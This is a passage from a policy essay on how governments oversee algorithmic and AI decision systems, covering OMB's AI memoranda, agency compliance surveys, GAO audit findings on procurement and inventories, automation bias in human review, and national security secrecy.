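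A person who appeals against a decision is claiming that the system got her case wrong. Even if the system is right in 95% of cases, that figure can't show whether hers is among the other 5%.

Medicine differs in other ways too. A patient can usually refuse a drug, which her doctor prescribes for her benefit, but a claimant cannot opt out of a fraud check that mainly benefits other people. A drug also keeps the same chemical formula after its trial, while a supplier may replace a language model halfway through a contract. Finally, a regulator examines a drug company's trials before approving the drug. An agency that tests its own model has no such check unless somebody creates one.

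The comparison is stronger for a model that only selects cases. Test results can justify using the model, and an official who then examines the evidence can give her own reasons for the decision. The claimant can challenge those reasons without knowing how the model selected the case, but may still object to the selection. This division of labour is much harder to maintain when a language model summarises the file, because the summary shapes the official's reasons.

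### Give someone the power to act

Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* that an explanation achieves little unless somebody has to fix the problem it reveals. Her example is the simple algorithm that assigned exam grades to students in England in 2020. It gave weight to each school's past results, which favoured rich schools. Students were outraged when they learned this, and they protested.

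Newman wants independent audits and updated liability rules as well as explanations, since users cannot be expected to judge a system or force changes to it on their own. She warns that explanations can mislead people or reveal private data. Like Busuioc, she suggests that some high-stakes decisions may be better made without deep learning.

The exam protests also show that explanations are useful, because students who knew about the weight given to past results could object to something specific. But Rotterdam did not use its bias check, and Idaho long failed to replace a formula that everyone could see. Both cases support Newman.

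An institution that is powerful enough can act even without an explanation of how a system works, as the court in The Hague did when it struck down the SyRI legislation. In effect, the judges made the state bear the consequences of the system's opacity. An ombudsman who can only recommend changes could not have done this.

### What American agencies must do

American federal rules, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), borrow from all three views but rely most heavily on testing. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A use can qualify even if a human oversees the decision.

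Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions. If the agency cannot access the code, model or data, it must query the service and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. It must also assess the system's purpose, expected benefits, data and effects on privacy and civil rights. Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document their compliance, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

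Small, short pilots are exempt from the requirements if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the waiver process dates from the Biden administration, but the explicit duty to disclose waivers publicly is new.

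OMB asks agencies for policies that aim to use models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible". This is far weaker than Busuioc's rule, and an agency can comply with it and still buy a black box. OMB also notes that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not sue an agency just for ignoring it.

A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchases. According to GAO's summary, agencies should work out early whether a purchase is likely to support a high-impact use and tell vendors what documentation that use will require. The memorandum encourages agencies to test products before awarding a contract. Agencies' independent evaluations should use data that the vendor has not seen and that resembles the data the system will handle.

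In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, or M-26-04, added rules for buying language models. The rules are meant to ensure that models are truthful and politically neutral, as an executive order from President Trump requires. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may ask for more, including features that make a model cite its sources, though citations cannot show what the model left out.

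OMB also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. That protects the vendors' property, but it means agencies cannuse most interpretability techniques unless the vendor cooperates. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

### Who met the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied with M-25-21. The required practices include testing, monitoring and a consistent appeal process.

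| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage |
| NASA | Reported safeguards for its one high-impact use, but had not finished the independent review |
| State | Gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses |
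| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for another |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

The agencies in the last row may have done the work without publishing it. But the lack of published work matters more at Homeland Security than at most agencies, because its uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration and other officers photograph people and identify them by searching a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

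Reclassification is harder to judge. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a research laboratory, which are unlikely to be used to decide anyone's rights. Still, each agency decides whether its own uses are high-impact, and has to do extra work if they are. FedScoop does not report that anyone outside the agencies checked these decisions.

### How agencies buy AI

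GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. The sample is too small to represent all purchases, but the problems GAO found would make any of the three approaches to oversight difficult.

Officials said they lacked data scientists and software engineers. At Veterans Affairs, staff buying a system to help assess benefit claims struggled to define what would make one bid better than another. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI did not yet exist.

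Contracts can also prevent testing. To save time, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps write plans for reducing disaster damage. It then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Another vendor added an unrequested chatbot to maintenance software that the General Services Administration was buying. An agency that acquires AI this way may have no testing terms in its contract.

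Agencies then failed to write down what they learned. FEMA staff found that a model for assessing damage from aerial photographs had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues, and the agency renewed the service for a year before retiring it.

Veterans Affairs tried software that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in survey answers, and dropped it in January 2023 because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. This is how testing is supposed to work, and the department did not need an explanation of the model to make the decision. But it recorded no lessons from the trial, even though it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to collect such lessons systematically.

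### Registers with gaps

Legislators cannot question an agency about a model they have never heard of, so public registers are a basic form of oversight. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and contracts, did not publish an inventory of its AI for any year from 2021 to 2024. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* explains how this happened.

SBA adopted a machine learning model in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes, but its officials believed the agency had no AI uses to report for 2021 to 2023 because they had looked only within the office of the chief information officer. In 2024 they compiled an internal list of 21 uses, and the agency promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but none appeared. Officials could not tell GAO why, because the responsible staff had left and nobody had documented the decisions.

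The SBA paused its AI uses in March 2025 and published its first inventory on 12 March 2026, listing seven early projects, none with end users yet. It agreed to write procedures for future reporting, as GAO recommended, and a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress would require it to do so. Model complexity played no part in this episode. GAO found the problem by asking for documents, after the public had gone without an inventory for years.

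GAO also found incomplete entries in other agencies' inventories for the 2022 financial year. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form. This saves paperwork, but it could make an official's use of a general chatbot to summarise benefit files hard to find.

British departments publish their records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common template for describing algorithmic tools. The number of published records is a limited measure of transparency. It includes the record for the Universal Credit Advances model, but the claimant could not learn from that record why the model selected her.

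An oversight body also needs the agency's internal records to investigate a particular case. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued in August, covers how American agencies should decide whether AI inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records. If an agency deletes an official's instruction to a chatbot and the summary it produced, a tribunal may not be able to establish what the official read before stopping someone's payments.

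### Does human review catch mistakes?

Governments often answer concerns about black boxes by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. But psychologists have found that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, a tendency called automation bias. Busuioc gives the example of pilots who follow a faulty navigation system. She also cites research suggesting that people may feel less responsible for a decision when a machine has recommended it.

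Reviewers can add their own bias to an algorithm's recommendations. In a 2019 experiment that Busuioc describes, Green and Chen showed members of the public an algorithm's risk assessments of criminal defendants. The participants followed its advice selectively, which led them to predict higher risks for Black defendants and lower risks for white ones. They were also poor at judging how well the algorithm performed.

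These participants were not judges, and Busuioc acknowledged in 2020 that robust studies of how algorithms affect real decision-makers were lacking. Some of the experts GAO consulted for its report on the SBA also warned about automation bias, but they were giving opinions, not measurements. The evidence is a reason to doubt that adding human review is enough to catch a model's mistakes, but it is too weak to show how often officials miss them.

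An agency can itself measure how well its officials catch a model's mistakes, but it needs to know more than how many recommendations they reject. Suppose they reject 2%. The model might be wrong 2% of the time, with officials catching every mistake, or wrong 20% of the time, with officials catching one mistake in ten. To find out which, the agency could plant 100 files with recommendations it knows to be wrong. Officials would catch all of them in the first case and about ten in the second.

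Britain's Department for Work and Pensions avoids part of the problem by hiding the Advances model's scores from its officials. They cannot defer to a score they never see, though they may guess that many of the requests they review are suspicious. An agency cannot hide a language model's summary, because the official is supposed to read it. It could instead give a sample of complete files to a second official who has not seen the summaries and compare the decisions, but this would take up some of the time the software was meant to save.

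### National security

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the use of AI in national security a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. Secrecy already hides much of what security agencies do, and they now use models that even their own staff may not be able to interpret. Outsiders who want to know why a system identified someone as a threat face both obstacles.

OMB excludes national security systems from M-25-21 and excuses the Defense Department and intelligence agencies from publishing inventories. An ordinary personnel system at the Defense Department could still count as high-impact and have to meet the minimum practices, but the public would have no inventory in which to find it. For language models, OMB encourages but does not require agencies to apply M-26-04 to national security systems where practicable.

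There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. An enemy who learned how a model recognises tanks could disguise them, and would be more skilled and motivated than most people who overclaim benefits. But judges, inspectors and legislators with security clearance could see the details, as with fraud models.

People affected by these systems may never find out that a decision was made about them, so they cannot appeal or ask for reasons. Testing is also harder, because an enemy changes its behaviour and the agency that chose a target may be the only body that knows whether the choice was right. Permitting only readable models would exclude much of this technology, since a points score cannot interpret satellite images. Oversight therefore depends heavily on the few reviewers who are allowed to examine these systems.

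Those reviewers can find serious problems without explaining a neural network. Maven, a programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, uses AI to find potential targets in images for people to assess. Officials told GAO that the Defense Department first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Because the contracts lacked clear terms, officials could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements before awarding the next contracts.

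The department has also used agreements that are generally exempt from federal purchasing regulations. In July 2025 it signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, with ceilings of $200 million. These agreements give the department flexibility and can attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts, but GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency.

A congressional committee with the right clearances could ask for test results for each version of a targeting model, the name of the person who approved its threshold, and the share of suggested targets that analysts rejected. If analysts rejected very few, the model might be accurate, or the analysts might simply be agreeing with it, so the committee would also need to know how often they caught mistakes planted to test them.
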